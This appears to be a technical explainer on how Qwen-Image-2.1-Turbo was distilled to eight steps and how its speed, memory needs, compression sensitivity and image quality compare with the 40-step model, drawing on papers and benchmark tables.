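The account so far treats the teacher's prediction as a plain one, but DMD usually strengthens it with classifier-free guidance. If A is the guided prediction, the correction becomes A − D_q, which splits into two parts:

A − D_q = (A − D_p) + (D_p − D_q)

The guidance part, A − D_p, equals (w − 1) times the difference between the teacher's predictions with and without the prompt. The matching part, D_p − D_q, is the correction from the previous example.

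*Decoupled DMD*, a 2025 paper by Dongyang Liu and colleagues, separated guidance from distribution matching. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, guidance accounts for most of the conversion from many steps to few, while distribution matching acts as a regulariser that suppresses artefacts.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher's outputs average 1 without the prompt and 0 with it. At τ = 0.5, its predictions are then y + 0.5 without the prompt and y with it. With a guidance weight of 4, the guidance part is (4 − 1) × (−0.5) = −1.5.

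| Student's mean | Matching part | Guidance part | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| −5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The guidance part is the same in every row, so by itself it would push the student's mean down for ever. In pictures, guidance that is too strong tends to produce garish colours and harsh contrast. The matching part grows as the student moves away from the teacher, and the two balance at −3. (The example shows why guidance needs a restraint, but not why it should be so effective at reducing the number of steps. That part of the finding rests on experiments.)

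But Qwen-Image-2.1 normally runs at w = 1, which would make the guidance part zero and remove what Liu and colleagues identified as the driver of distillation. Qwen may have turned guidance on for the teacher while training Turbo, even though users leave it off. Or the 40-step model may have absorbed the effect of guidance during its own training, in which case Turbo could learn it by matching the model's unguided predictions.

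### What Qwen did with version 2.0

Qwen's fullest official account of step distillation is a short section of the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*. The team wanted a student that kept the multi-step model's quality and prompt-following across portraits, landscapes and text. It called this highly challenging because large multimodal models have complex architectures. It also noted that most earlier studies had tested their methods on ImageNet, where the model gets only a category such as "goldfish", so it was unclear how well those methods would work for written prompts and editing. The team chose DMD because it had proved stable and worked on varied architectures, such as Stable Diffusion.

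The procedure is the same as the one described above, but with the gradient written in terms of scores instead of clean pictures. The fake score model trains on the student's samples by flow matching. The picture to be corrected can be either the finished output or the clean picture implied at an intermediate step. The team draws noise levels from a prescribed distribution, such as the logit-normal, which favors middle levels over extreme ones.

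The result, Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation, makes a picture in four evaluations. The only evidence for its quality is one figure comparing its pictures with those of a 40-step model. The team calls the results "visually comparable", but the section includes no scores or human ratings. The figure's caption says the prompts include portraits, landscapes and natural scenes, but doesn't mention text or editing, although text rendering was one of the abilities the team had set out to preserve. The section also doesn't give the number of training rounds, the prompts or the guidance weight.

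It also identifies the multi-step teacher inconsistently, as Qwen-Image-2.0-Base (the model before reinforcement learning) in the text and as Qwen-Image-2.0-RL (the model after it) in the figure. Perhaps the team trained the student with Base and then compared it with the stronger RL model, which would be a harder test than the text implies.

### The choice of teacher and data

A month later, Wu and colleagues published a more detailed study of the same task, and its results suggest that the choice of teacher matters a great deal. They too used DMD to distill Qwen-Image-2.0 into a four-evaluation student, which they called Qwen-Image-Flash. NVIDIA has a different model of the same name, which ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026) describes as a DMD2 version of the first, 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image.

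When Wu and colleagues used the RL model as the only teacher, the student improved at first and then deteriorated, producing distorted structures and matching the prompt less closely. They suspect that reinforcement learning produces a distribution that a heavily compressed student can't easily imitate. They instead used only Base for the first three steps, while the overall structure forms, and an equal blend of Base and RL for the fourth. Training then stayed stable, and the student gained some of the RL model's strengths.

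The choice of training prompts also mattered. The researchers had a language model write 20,000 prompts each for landscapes, portraits and text-heavy images, then trained a student on each of five combinations of these sets. Two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, scored the results from 1 to 5 on a test with 600 prompts of each type.

| Training prompts | All test images, Gemini | All test images, GPT | Text-heavy images, Gemini | Text-heavy images, GPT |
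|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 3.30 | 4.13 | 3.01 | 3.77 |
| Portraits | 3.42 | 4.15 | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Text-heavy images | 2.63 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 2.64 |
| Landscapes and portraits | 3.40 | 4.06 | 3.04 | 3.62 |
| All three | 3.02 | 3.62 | 2.05 | 2.54 |

The student trained on text-heavy prompts was worse at text than the one trained on portraits, by more than a point on both judges' scales. Adding text prompts to the other two types also made the student worse at text. Too little exposure to text can't explain this, since the text-only student saw nothing else. A team that wants its fast model to make good posters can't count on training it on posters. The student presumably inherits most of its spelling ability from the teacher's weights, and distillation can damage that ability.

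Each student trained for only 2,000 rounds of 64 examples, or 128,000 examples in total. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, pre-training Qwen-Image-2.0 took 700,000 rounds of at least 16,000 examples, or at least 87,500 times as many examples in total. Each distillation example takes more computation because it involves several networks, but the total computation is still far smaller. If Turbo was trained similarly, that would help explain its release only three weeks after the 40-step model.

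### Generation and editing in one student

The DMD procedure is the same for editing, except that the student, the teacher and the fake score model also receive the source image and the instruction. It is unclear how much of the training should go to editing, so Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of generation to editing examples while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

| Generation : editing | Editing score, Gemini | Editing score, GPT | Generation score, Gemini | Generation score, GPT |
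|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 2.77 | 3.28 | 3.56 | 4.15 |
| 9 : 1 | 2.58 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 4.18 |
| 7 : 3 | 2.87 | 3.36 | 3.60 | 4.20 |
| 5 : 5 | 2.97 | 3.41 | 3.65 | 4.16 |

A student distilled without any editing examples could still edit, presumably because it started with the teacher's weights. The team adopted the equal mixture, which gave the best editing scores overall, but both judges preferred the student trained on the 7:3 mixture for changing the text in an image.

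The editing examples did no visible harm to image generation. Average generation scores rose in every mixture, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that editing examples improve generation, but the gains were only 0.01 to 0.09 on a five-point scale. The lack of visible harm is useful for a model like Turbo, which has to generate and edit images with one set of weights.

### Where reinforcement learning fits in

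Reinforcement learning, unlike step distillation, aims to improve the pictures without changing the number of steps. In Qwen's version, the model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, reward models trained on human preferences score them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce pictures like the higher-scoring ones. Qwen has also trained separate versions for generation and editing and merged them by what it calls on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns to match the directions that the specialised teachers predict along the student's own path. Despite the name, this combines the teachers' skills and isn't meant to reduce the number of steps.

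A team can apply reinforcement learning before step distillation, so that the student learns from a better teacher, or afterwards, to improve the student directly. Wu and colleagues applied it first, then distilled the student from the blended teacher. *LLaDA-Image* applies it after distillation. Baidu credits both DMD and reinforcement learning for its eight-step model but doesn't say which came first.

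Qwen hasn't disclosed which order it used for Turbo, or whether it used reinforcement learning at all. If Turbo's only teacher was a model already tuned with reinforcement learning, the team must have overcome the instability that its own researchers reported in June. Turbo's eight steps may have helped, since Wu and colleagues attributed the instability to how little a four-step student can imitate.

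## How much faster is Turbo, and what hardware does it need?

Turbo takes eight sampling steps instead of 40, and at the usual settings it also runs the image network a fifth as many times. It is less than five times faster overall, because some of the work happens once per picture regardless of the number of steps.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two models without guidance, so Turbo made 8 function evaluations per picture and the 40-step model made 40. The setting was their choice rather than something Qwen stated about Turbo, but it fits the guidance-free pipeline that both models share.

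One evaluation should take about the same time in both models on the same machine, at the same image size and numerical precision, because the two networks have the same structure.

### From evaluations to seconds

A simple formula gives the time for one picture:

total time = fixed work + prefix computation + steps × time per step

The fixed work includes running the encoder on the request and the decoder on the finished latent. Some applications first expand a short prompt into a longer one, which is also fixed work if a language model does it when the request arrives. Zhao and colleagues used expanded prompts when they tested Turbo and the 40-step model. The prefix computation is the transformer's single pass over the prompt and reference images, which fills the prefix cache.

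Suppose the fixed work takes 2 seconds, each step takes 0.5 seconds and the prompt is too short to affect the time. The 40-step model then takes 2 + (40 × 0.5) = 22 seconds and Turbo takes 2 + (8 × 0.5) = 6 seconds, so Turbo is about 3.7 times as fast. These figures and all those in the table below are invented.

| Invented case | Fixed work | Prefix | Time per step | 40 steps | 8 steps | Speed-up |
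|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt, large picture | 2 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 22 s | 6 s | 3.7× |
| Text prompt, small picture | 1 s | 0 s | 0.1 s | 5 s | 1.8 s | 2.8× |
| Many references, same step time | 2 s | 6 s | 0.5 s | 28 s | 12 s | 2.3× |
| Many references, slower steps | 2 s | 6 s | 0.7 s | 36 s | 13.6 s | 2.6× |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it. Reference images also lengthen each step in both models, because the model has to compare the noisy tokens with all the stored keys. This raises the speed-up a little, since Turbo runs 32 fewer of these longer steps. Software that doesn't use the prefix cache repeats the prefix work at every step, which slows both models further and moves the speed-up back towards five times.

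With guidance on, the 40-step model in the first row would take 2 + 40 = 42 seconds, and Turbo would be seven times faster. Published speed-ups therefore depend partly on the slower model's guidance setting.

The first image of a session is a poor test of speed because, as Unsloth warns, it may take longer while the model downloads and loads. If loading took 20 seconds, the times in the first row would rise from 22 and 6 seconds to 42 and 26, and Turbo would seem only 1.6 times faster.

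Fixed work also limits how much time cutting more steps could save. In the first row, it makes up 9% of the 40-step model's time but a third of Turbo's. A four-step model of the same size, such as the one Zhao and colleagues trained, would take 4 seconds. That would save only 2 seconds over Turbo, whereas going from 40 steps to eight saved 16.

Users can measure the time per step and the time for everything else on their own machine by timing Turbo at two step counts. If a picture takes 6 seconds with eight steps and 10 seconds with 16, the extra eight steps took 4 seconds, or 0.5 seconds each. The eight-step picture therefore spent 4 seconds on steps and 2 seconds on everything else. The 16-step picture may look wrong, but that doesn't affect the timing.

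### The eight-step schedule

The schedule is the list of noise levels at which the steps start and end. Diffusers stores the schedule's settings in the same download as the weights, so loading Turbo in the standard way should also load the schedule Qwen chose. For the 40-step model, Unsloth advises Diffusers users to leave the pipeline's scheduler and its configuration unchanged. The basic sample code on Qwen's Hugging Face page for Turbo passes only a prompt and leaves the number of steps to the software's defaults, so it is safer to set eight steps explicitly.

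Schedules for flow-matching models are often uneven. A common way to space them starts with equal steps and then changes each noise level τ with a setting s, called the flow shift:

shifted τ = sτ / (1 + (s − 1)τ)

Setting s = 1 leaves the noise schedule unchanged. Higher values raise the noise levels in the middle of the schedule, so more of the steps happen while the picture is still very noisy and its layout is forming. Large pictures tend to need this because their neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and it takes more noise to hide what they have in common.

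As an illustration, here are eight equal steps and the same steps with a shift of 3. Turbo's own levels may differ.

| Noise level after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Shift of 3 | 0.955 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.643 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the shift, the first step lowers the noise level by less than 0.05 and the last by 0.3. Four equal steps with the same shift would lower the noise level from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. NVIDIA's four-step version of the first Qwen-Image uses this same schedule.

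There seem to be no published tests of Turbo at step counts other than eight. More steps usually reduce an ordinary model's error, but training may have fitted a distilled model's predictions to a few particular jumps. With the shifted schedule above, each step of a four-step run would start at a noise level that also occurs in the eight-step run, but would have to jump further. A 16-step run would add eight noise levels that the eight-step run doesn't use and take up to twice as long, and it might not produce a better picture.

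Steps can become highly specialised. Zhao and colleagues found that in a four-step student of the image model FLUX.2-klein-4B, the intermediate estimates of the finished picture reached 3.3 times the final output's norm, a measure of the overall size of its numbers. The later steps bring the estimates back down, so a sampler that skipped those steps could produce a badly distorted picture. That student's training method constrains the intermediate steps unusually little, so Turbo may tolerate skipped steps better.

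### Measured times

There seems to be no published timing of Turbo that names the graphics card, resolution and precision. Zhao and colleagues compared Turbo with the 40-step model by scoring the pictures, but did not compare their speed.

In *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, Martindale (2026) reports that the 40-step model takes less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a 2020 NVIDIA graphics card with 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The article came out more than two weeks before Turbo. Its summary doesn't give the resolution, the number of steps or the precision, or who measured the time.

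If that figure is for 40 evaluations and includes 2 seconds of fixed work, Turbo would take less than 2 + 28/5 = 7.6 seconds under the same conditions. With 5 seconds of fixed work, it would take less than 10 seconds. These projections would be too low if the original test used fewer than 40 evaluations.

Timings of other models show that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to speed. In *Image diffusion speeds*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user timed several models with Diffusers at 1024 × 1024, after compiling each one (a slow, one-time preparation of the code for the hardware). The last column below is the total time divided by the number of steps, so it includes a share of the work that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

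| Model | Steps | Time | Time divided by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 4 | 4.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 9 | 7.2 s | 0.8 s |
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 8 | 11.2 s | 1.4 s |
| SDXL 1.0 | 30 | 11.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Krea2-Turbo | 8 | 39.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 50 | 61.0 s | 1.2 s |

ERNIE-Image-Turbo and Krea2-Turbo both ran eight steps, but one took three and a half times as long as the other. The older, smaller SDXL ran 30 steps in about the same time as ERNIE-Image-Turbo's eight. Another user in the thread reported 15 to 17 seconds for Krea2-Turbo at the same resolution, less than half the first user's time, so speed also depends heavily on the hardware and software setup. A useful test of Turbo would run it and the 40-step model on the same machine with identical settings, after generating a warm-up picture.

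### Why fewer steps don't save memory

Turbo needs about as much memory as the 40-step model. The weights have to be available whether the network runs eight times or 40. Each step needs the same amount of working memory and can reuse the memory from the step before, so running fewer steps doesn't reduce peak memory use. Unsloth similarly notes that lowering the 40-step model's step count speeds up generation but may not resolve memory limits.

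NVIDIA's four-step version of the first Qwen-Image illustrates this. The 16-bit version peaks at 57.4 GB of memory when it makes a 1024 × 1024 picture, according to mlx-community's *Qwen-Image-Flash-8bit*, a page for a compressed copy that runs on Apple computers. The 16-bit files take up 57.7 GB, so the weights account for nearly all of the memory. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowers the peak to 30.0 GB with the same four steps.

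The sample code for Turbo loads the model in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number. At that size, the 7-billion-parameter transformer takes about 14 GB and the 8-billion-parameter encoder about 16 GB. Together they take about 30 GB, before counting the VAE and working memory, which is too much for a 24 GB card to hold at once. The RTX 3090 in the Tom's Hardware figure therefore probably ran a compressed copy or used offloading, which keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and moves it to the graphics card when needed.

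Unsloth suggests these starting points for the 40-step model. It describes the memory figures as estimates, not tested minimums.

| Hardware | Version of the model | Picture size |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 8-bit | 512 × 512 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| No graphics card, 12–16 GB of ordinary memory | 4-bit, with a 4-bit encoder | Not given |
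| Apple computer with 12–16 GB or more | GGUF, a file format for compressed models | Not given |

The encoder may be the reason a 24 GB card can make only a small picture with an 8-bit transformer of about 7 GB. If the encoder stays in 16 bits, it and the transformer together take up about 23 GB, leaving almost no room for anything else. Someone short of memory may gain more from compressing or offloading the encoder than from compressing the transformer further.

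The table does not cover the model's full 2K output, which needs more working memory because it has more tokens. Reference images also increase memory use through the prefix cache.

The same estimates should be a fair guide to compressed copies of Turbo in the same formats. *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, from abenzerps, provides compressed copies as GGUF files, in a version for Apple's MLX software, and in FP8 and NVFP4, which are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats.

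### Offloading favours Turbo

Turbo doesn't lower peak memory use, but it can make a small graphics card more practical because it takes fewer steps. Unsloth says its 8-bit floating-point version of the 40-step model can run on a 6 GB card with offloading. The file is 7.12 GB, so the card can't hold the whole transformer, and the software has to reload at least some of the weights at every step.

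If it brought in all of them at every step, a 40-step picture would require moving 285 GB and an eight-step picture 57 GB. At an assumed 20 GB per second, the transfers would take about 14 seconds for 40 steps and 3 seconds for eight. Offloading adds time to every step here, so Turbo cuts the total transfer time fivefold.

On a larger card, the software might need to swap the encoder and the transformer only once per picture. Turbo doesn't shorten that swap.

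### What compression does to the picture

Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes the network's predictions and therefore changes the picture. Unsloth measured this effect on the 40-step model for two 8-bit formats. INT8 uses evenly spaced values, while FP8 has more of its values near zero.

| Measure | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average LPIPS | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| Highest LPIPS | 0.167 | 0.329 |
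| Average SSIM | 0.936 | 0.899 |
| File size | 7.26 GB | 7.12 GB |

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two pictures look by running both through a network trained to recognise images and comparing the network's internal responses at each position. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the two pictures, and identical pictures score 1.

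INT8 came closer than FP8 on every measure, with a file only 2% larger, and Unsloth uses it by default. The gap was wider in an earlier model. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2512-FP8* reports an LPIPS of 0.036 for INT8 and 0.137 for FP8, each measured against the 16-bit model's picture from the same seed (the number that determines the starting noise). The scores for the 40-step model presumably come from the same kind of comparison.

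Such scores measure how much quantization changes an image, so LPIPS rises if a cup moves slightly to the left, even though the picture is no worse. Unsloth's figures also cover only the 8-bit formats, while most of its suggestions for smaller machines use 4-bit files. To limit the loss of quality, Unsloth measures how sensitive different parts of the network are to quantization and keeps the important layers at higher precision.

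It is unclear whether Turbo would lose more or less than the 40-step model from the same compression. Suppose quantization adds the same error of 0.01 to one number in the predicted direction at every step. The steps together cover a noise range of 1 in both models, so the corresponding number in the final latent is off by 0.01 after either eight steps or 40. If errors of that size instead vary randomly from step to step, they partly cancel, and more so over more steps. The typical final error is then 0.01/√8, or 0.0035, for eight equal steps and 0.01/√40, or 0.0016, for 40. By this estimate, Turbo would be between 1 and about 2.2 times as sensitive to compression as the 40-step model. The estimate ignores how an error in one step changes the input to the next, which could make Turbo more or less sensitive than this.

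## How good are Turbo's images compared with the 40-step model's?

Even without compression, eight long steps could produce worse pictures than 40 short ones. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with each model, and Turbo's scored about as well on average. They tested only pictures generated from written prompts, at roughly half the full 2K size on each side, and didn't check spelling or editing.

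According to 杨's account of the launch, Qwen says Turbo keeps the ability to create 2K images. This claim covers only image size, and a 2K portrait can still have errors such as a hand with six fingers.

The showcase on Qwen's page for Turbo establishes that the model can produce good images, but not how often it does. If, hypothetically, each poster had only a 30% chance of coming out well, someone who made eight would still have a 94% chance of getting at least one good one to show. A fair comparison therefore needs both models' images for the same prompts, with none left out.

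### Benchmarks of the 40-step model

Alibaba has made bolder claims for the 40-step model. According to Martindale, Alibaba says the model beats Google's image model Nano Banana 2.0 on internal benchmarks. In the headline of Martindale's article, the model is also described as competitive with image models from OpenAI and Meta. The article appeared in September, before Turbo's release, so these claims aren't about Turbo.

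The team also has a public benchmark, described in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), with 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. A judge model scores every picture on 56 criteria under five headings: quality, aesthetics, match with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. The team built the judge from one of its own language models, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained it on ratings by 80 annotators from art academies.

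The paper came out in May, four months before Qwen-Image-2.1, so the only related model it ranks is the older Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, which came fifth of 18 models on both the Chinese and English prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first, scoring 64.7 in Chinese and 65.2 in English. Even the best models scored below 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and physical contact.

A high score for the 40-step model on this benchmark wouldn't carry over to Turbo, because the two models have different weights and therefore make different images. Zhao and colleagues found the two about equal, but they measured something else, so their result wouldn't justify applying the score to Turbo either. If Turbo's images had slightly more attractive lighting and slightly worse hands, an overall preference score might not change, but the anatomy score would fall.

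Li and colleagues released both the prompts and the judge, so anyone can run the two models through the benchmark. A small gap between them would still be hard to interpret, because a judge can rank very different models well and still put two similar ones in the wrong order. The judge's rankings agree closely with those of human experts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. But in a ranking of 18 models, swapping two neighbours lowers that correlation only from 1 to 0.998.

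### A direct test of Turbo

Zhao and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts for comparing image models. They expanded the prompts with Qwen's official rewriting method and generated five images per prompt, each from a different random seed, which sets the starting noise. Both models received the same expanded prompts, seeds and aspect ratios.

Seven automatic measures then scored the pictures. The main one, HPSv3++, is a recent version of the Human Preference Score, a neural network that estimates how much people would like a picture made for a given prompt. Its scores have no unit, but higher is better on all seven measures.

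| Measure | What it estimates | 40-step model | Turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3++ | Human preference | 13.767 | 13.850 | +0.083 |
| HPSv3 | Human preference | 12.493 | 12.171 | −0.322 |
| PickScore | Human preference | 23.097 | 23.023 | −0.074 |
| LAION Aesthetic | Attractiveness, ignoring the prompt | 5.671 | 5.675 | +0.004 |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preference | 0.2974 | 0.2985 | +0.0011 |
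| ImageReward | Human preference | 1.057 | 1.064 | +0.007 |
| CLIP score | Match between picture and prompt | 0.3144 | 0.3164 | +0.0020 |

Turbo does better than the 40-step model on five measures and worse on two. HPSv3++ and HPSv3 are meant to estimate much the same thing, but Turbo does better on one and worse on the other, so quoting only one could suggest either a gain or a loss.

The table has no margins of error, so only a rough check for chance is possible. Five pictures of one prompt aren't independent, so it is safest to treat the 200 prompts as the sample. A gap is unlikely to be chance if it is more than about two standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the gap from prompt to prompt, divided by √200 (about 14.1). Turbo's lead on HPSv3++ would pass this test only if that standard deviation were below 0.59 points, which would be very little variation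 for scores near 14. Its deficit on HPSv3 would pass at anything below 2.3 points. The deficit is therefore more likely to be real than the lead, assuming that the two scores vary by similar amounts.

Chance in training also affects the scores. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same configuration twice on two other image models, the HPSv3++ differences between the runs had standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.11. Training Turbo a second time might therefore change its score by as much as its lead over the 40-step model.

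Zhao and colleagues are promoting their own method, and one of their institutions, StepFun, develops AI models. These interests are less likely to bias this comparison than the others in their paper, because both models are Qwen's and the researchers had little reason to favour either.

### What the averages can hide

The average score can stay level or rise even as the worst pictures get worse. Suppose Turbo made 95 of every 100 pictures slightly more appealing, raising their scores by 0.2 points each, but spoiled the other five, lowering theirs by 2.2 points each. The average would rise by 0.08, almost exactly the lead in the table. The five failures would matter to a user who needs one reliable picture, and counting unusable pictures would reveal them.

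Each score also covers only one picture, so the scores don't measure variety. Five nearly identical kitchens from five seeds would get the same average as five different kitchens of equal appeal. Lost variety is a reasonable concern with a distilled model, especially if Qwen used DMD, which penalizes omissions only lightly. The test already includes five pictures per prompt, so someone could measure how much they differ for each model.

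The test also shows little about how well Turbo follows a long, detailed description, because the models drew from the longer, rewritten prompts but the measures compared each picture with the original prompt. If the original asked for a red car and the rewrite added a shop awning, leaving out the awning wouldn't lower the score. Zhao and colleagues used a separate test of detailed prompts, DPG-Bench, for the other image models in the paper, but they don't report DPG-Bench results for Qwen-Image-2.1.

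They also ran both models in the 1K size range. A 2K picture can show small faces, distant windows and other details more clearly than a 1K picture can. Turbo might do equally well at 2K, but these scores don't measure that.

### Why did some four-step models score higher?

Zhao and colleagues also distilled the 40-step model into three students that need four steps. They trained one with DMD2, one with a related method called trajectory distribution matching (TDM), and one with their own method, eDMD. All three scored higher than the 40-step model on HPSv3++, and two scored higher than Turbo.

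| Measure | Turbo, 8 steps | DMD2, 4 steps | TDM, 4 steps | eDMD, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3++ | 13.850 | 14.212 | 13.787 | 14.691 |
| HPSv3 | 12.171 | 13.073 | 12.804 | 13.186 |
| PickScore | 23.023 | 23.090 | 23.101 | 23.175 |
| LAION Aesthetic | 5.675 | 5.781 | 5.743 | 5.788 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.2985 | 0.3032 | 0.3003 | 0.3109 |
| ImageReward | 1.064 | 1.049 | 1.072 | 1.104 |
| CLIP score | 0.3164 | 0.3126 | 0.3129 | 0.3138 |

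The three methods differ mainly in what they train the fake score model on. DMD2 uses predictions from all the steps, TDM uses the half-finished pictures between steps, and eDMD uses only finished pictures.

The earlier example with single numbers shows why this matters. The teacher's outputs follow N(0,1). Suppose a two-step student's finished outputs do too, so the student needs no correction, but its first-step predictions follow N(2,1). A fake score model trained only on finished outputs predicts y at τ = 0.5, as the teacher does, so the correction is zero.

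If the fake score model trains equally on both steps, its best prediction becomes y plus the probability that the noisy value came from the first step.

| Noisy value y | Chance that it came from the first step | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |

The correction is negative everywhere, so training would push the finished outputs below 0 even though they were already right. Zhao and colleagues call this push the reference residual and prove that it disappears only when the fake score model has learned the distribution of the finished outputs. When they removed this feature from eDMD on two other image models, HPSv3++ fell by 1.0 and 1.6 points, more than when they removed either of the method's other two components.

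One of those other components is meant to improve fine detail. For the last student step at low noise, eDMD has the teacher take four short steps instead of making a single, blurrier prediction. The researchers tested this on a toy data set shaped like a branching tree. At a noise level of 0.45, 96% of the four-step predictions landed on the tree, compared with 42% of the single predictions.

eDMD's lead on Qwen-Image-2.1 has another possible source. Zhao and colleagues strengthened its teacher with perturbed-attention guidance, which disrupts the attention in one layer, compares the resulting prediction with the normal one, and pushes the teacher further from the disrupted version. The DMD2 and TDM students in the table did without it. When the researchers gave those methods the same guidance, eDMD still led on HPSv3++, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. But TDM edged ahead on HPSv3 and PickScore,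 and DMD2 on LAION Aesthetic and CLIP score, so eDMD's lead shrank from seven measures to three.

(The DMD2 result also bears on how Qwen could have trained Turbo. That student learned from the 40-step model's unguided predictions and still outscored it on HPSv3++, so distilling this model doesn't seem to require guidance.)

The researchers saved each student at several points in training and reported the version with the highest HPSv3++ on the same 200 prompts. This can favor a version that scored well by chance, so they repeated the selection 1,000 times, each time choosing on a random half of the prompts and scoring on the other half. eDMD came first every time, by an average of 0.47 points over the strongest rival method, so luck in choosing the version doesn't explain its lead over DMD2 and TDM.

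Zhao and colleagues trained their four-step student on written prompts at 1K and chose the version with the best preference score. Qwen needed one set of weights that also edits pictures and works at 2K, and may have accepted a lower preference score in exchange. Given these differences, the comparison doesn't show that four steps are better than eight, and it is fair that the paper lists Turbo as an unranked reference.

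A student can score higher than its teacher without drawing any better if it avoids the kinds of pictures that score low. Suppose the teacher makes 90 ordinary pictures that score 15 and 10 odd ones that score 3, for an average of 13.8. A student that made only ordinary pictures of the same quality would average 15. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the odd pictures were mistakes or just unusual. Something like this may explain the four-step students' scores, though the paper doesn't test it on Qwen-Image-2.1.

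Turbo's average is closer than eDMD's to the 40-step model's on six of the seven measures, which may reassure someone who wants a faster version of the same model rather than a different one that scores higher. Similar averages don't guarantee similar pictures, but the paper's appendix shows a few examples from all five models side by side, with the same rewritten prompt and starting noise in each row, so readers can judge the resemblance in those cases.

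### Text in pictures

None of the seven measures checks spelling. CLIP score comes closest because it compares the picture with the prompt, but it reduces the whole picture to one list of numbers, which a single wrong letter barely changes. A preference network may also score an attractive poster with a spelling mistake higher than a plain one that is spelled correctly.

A proper test would have a program or a person read the lettering and compare it with the words in the prompt. The score would depend on whether the test counted correct letters or faultless images. If a shop sign should read "OPEN TILL LATE" and the last letter is an F, 11 of the 12 letters (92%) are right, but the shop can't use the sign. A model that gets 99% of letters right, with mistakes scattered at random, would produce a faultless 12-letter sign 89% of the time and a faultless 200-letter poster only 13% of the time.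 So even a small drop in per-letter accuracy could matter for the posters in Qwen's showcase.

There are two reasons to suspect that Turbo renders text less well. Wu and colleagues' experiments with the previous version showed that distillation can damage text even when the training prompts ask for a lot of it. Small letters also depend on fine detail, which forms late in the process, when little noise remains. If both models used a flow shift of 3, the 40-step model would take five steps to go from a noise level of 0.3 to 0, and Turbo would take one. Turbo's training may compensate for that, and its actual schedule may be better for small details.

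Li and colleagues' benchmark includes text rendering and has prompts in both Chinese and English. Testing Turbo in both languages would be useful because many Chinese characters pack more strokes into the same space than Latin letters do, so a model's Chinese text could get worse even if its English spelling did not.

### Editing

Zhao and colleagues' test included no source pictures, so its scores don't apply to editing. 杨 attributes the better preservation of faces and products to Qwen-Image-2.1, and says only that Turbo edits in eight steps and supports 2K. This doesn't show that Turbo preserves them equally well.

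The cut in steps could reduce quality less in editing than in generation, because a reference picture rules out most of the pictures that a noisy grid could become. A request to change the colour of a jacket allows far fewer results than a request for "a man in a jacket", so the path from noise to picture may be straighter and easier to cover in eight steps. This is a guess based on how the sampler works, and a request to replace an entire background would allow almost as many results as an ordinary prompt.

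On the other hand, errors are easier to spot in an edited picture than in one made from scratch, because viewers may know what the subject should look like. They can see, for example, that a friend's nose has changed.

A test of editing needs at least two scores, one for carrying out the instruction and one for leaving everything else alone. If only preservation were scored, a model would get full marks for returning the source picture untouched, and if only the instruction were scored, it could get them for drawing a new scene from scratch. For changes to a marked area, a tester could compare the pixels outside it with the original. A face recognition program could check whether the person is still the same. Jobs with several reference pictures need their own test, since a model might copy one face well but blend two together.

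### Votes by people

Having people vote between pairs of images would avoid the biases of a scoring network. Some public leaderboards use such votes, but readers have to check which model an entry refers to. According to 杨, Qwen launched paid access to Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro and Turbo on the same day, so an entry labelled only "Qwen-Image-2.1" could be Pro, the 40-step model with open weights, or Turbo.

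The number of votes matters too. If two models are equally good, each will usually get between 40% and 60% of 100 votes. Narrowing that range to 48% to 52% takes about 2,500 votes. The average scores of Turbo and the 40-step model are so close that a few dozen comparisons on a forum could easily favour either one.

Even a small test can reveal a large weakness. Someone who makes product posters could run 50 of their own jobs through both models with the same prompts, hide which model made each image, and count the unusable ones. If 15 of Turbo's images were unusable and only two of the 40-step model's were, that would be strong evidence that Turbo is less reliable for this kind of work, whatever the average preference scores were.

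## What have similar step reductions cost other image models?

Developers have published scores for three other image models before and after a similar cut in steps. On the English version of OneIG-Bench, which averages five abilities, all three models' scores fell by about 3%. Developers also published the five separate scores for two of the models. Both models' scores for variety between pictures fell by more than a quarter, while their scores on most lettering tests changed little.

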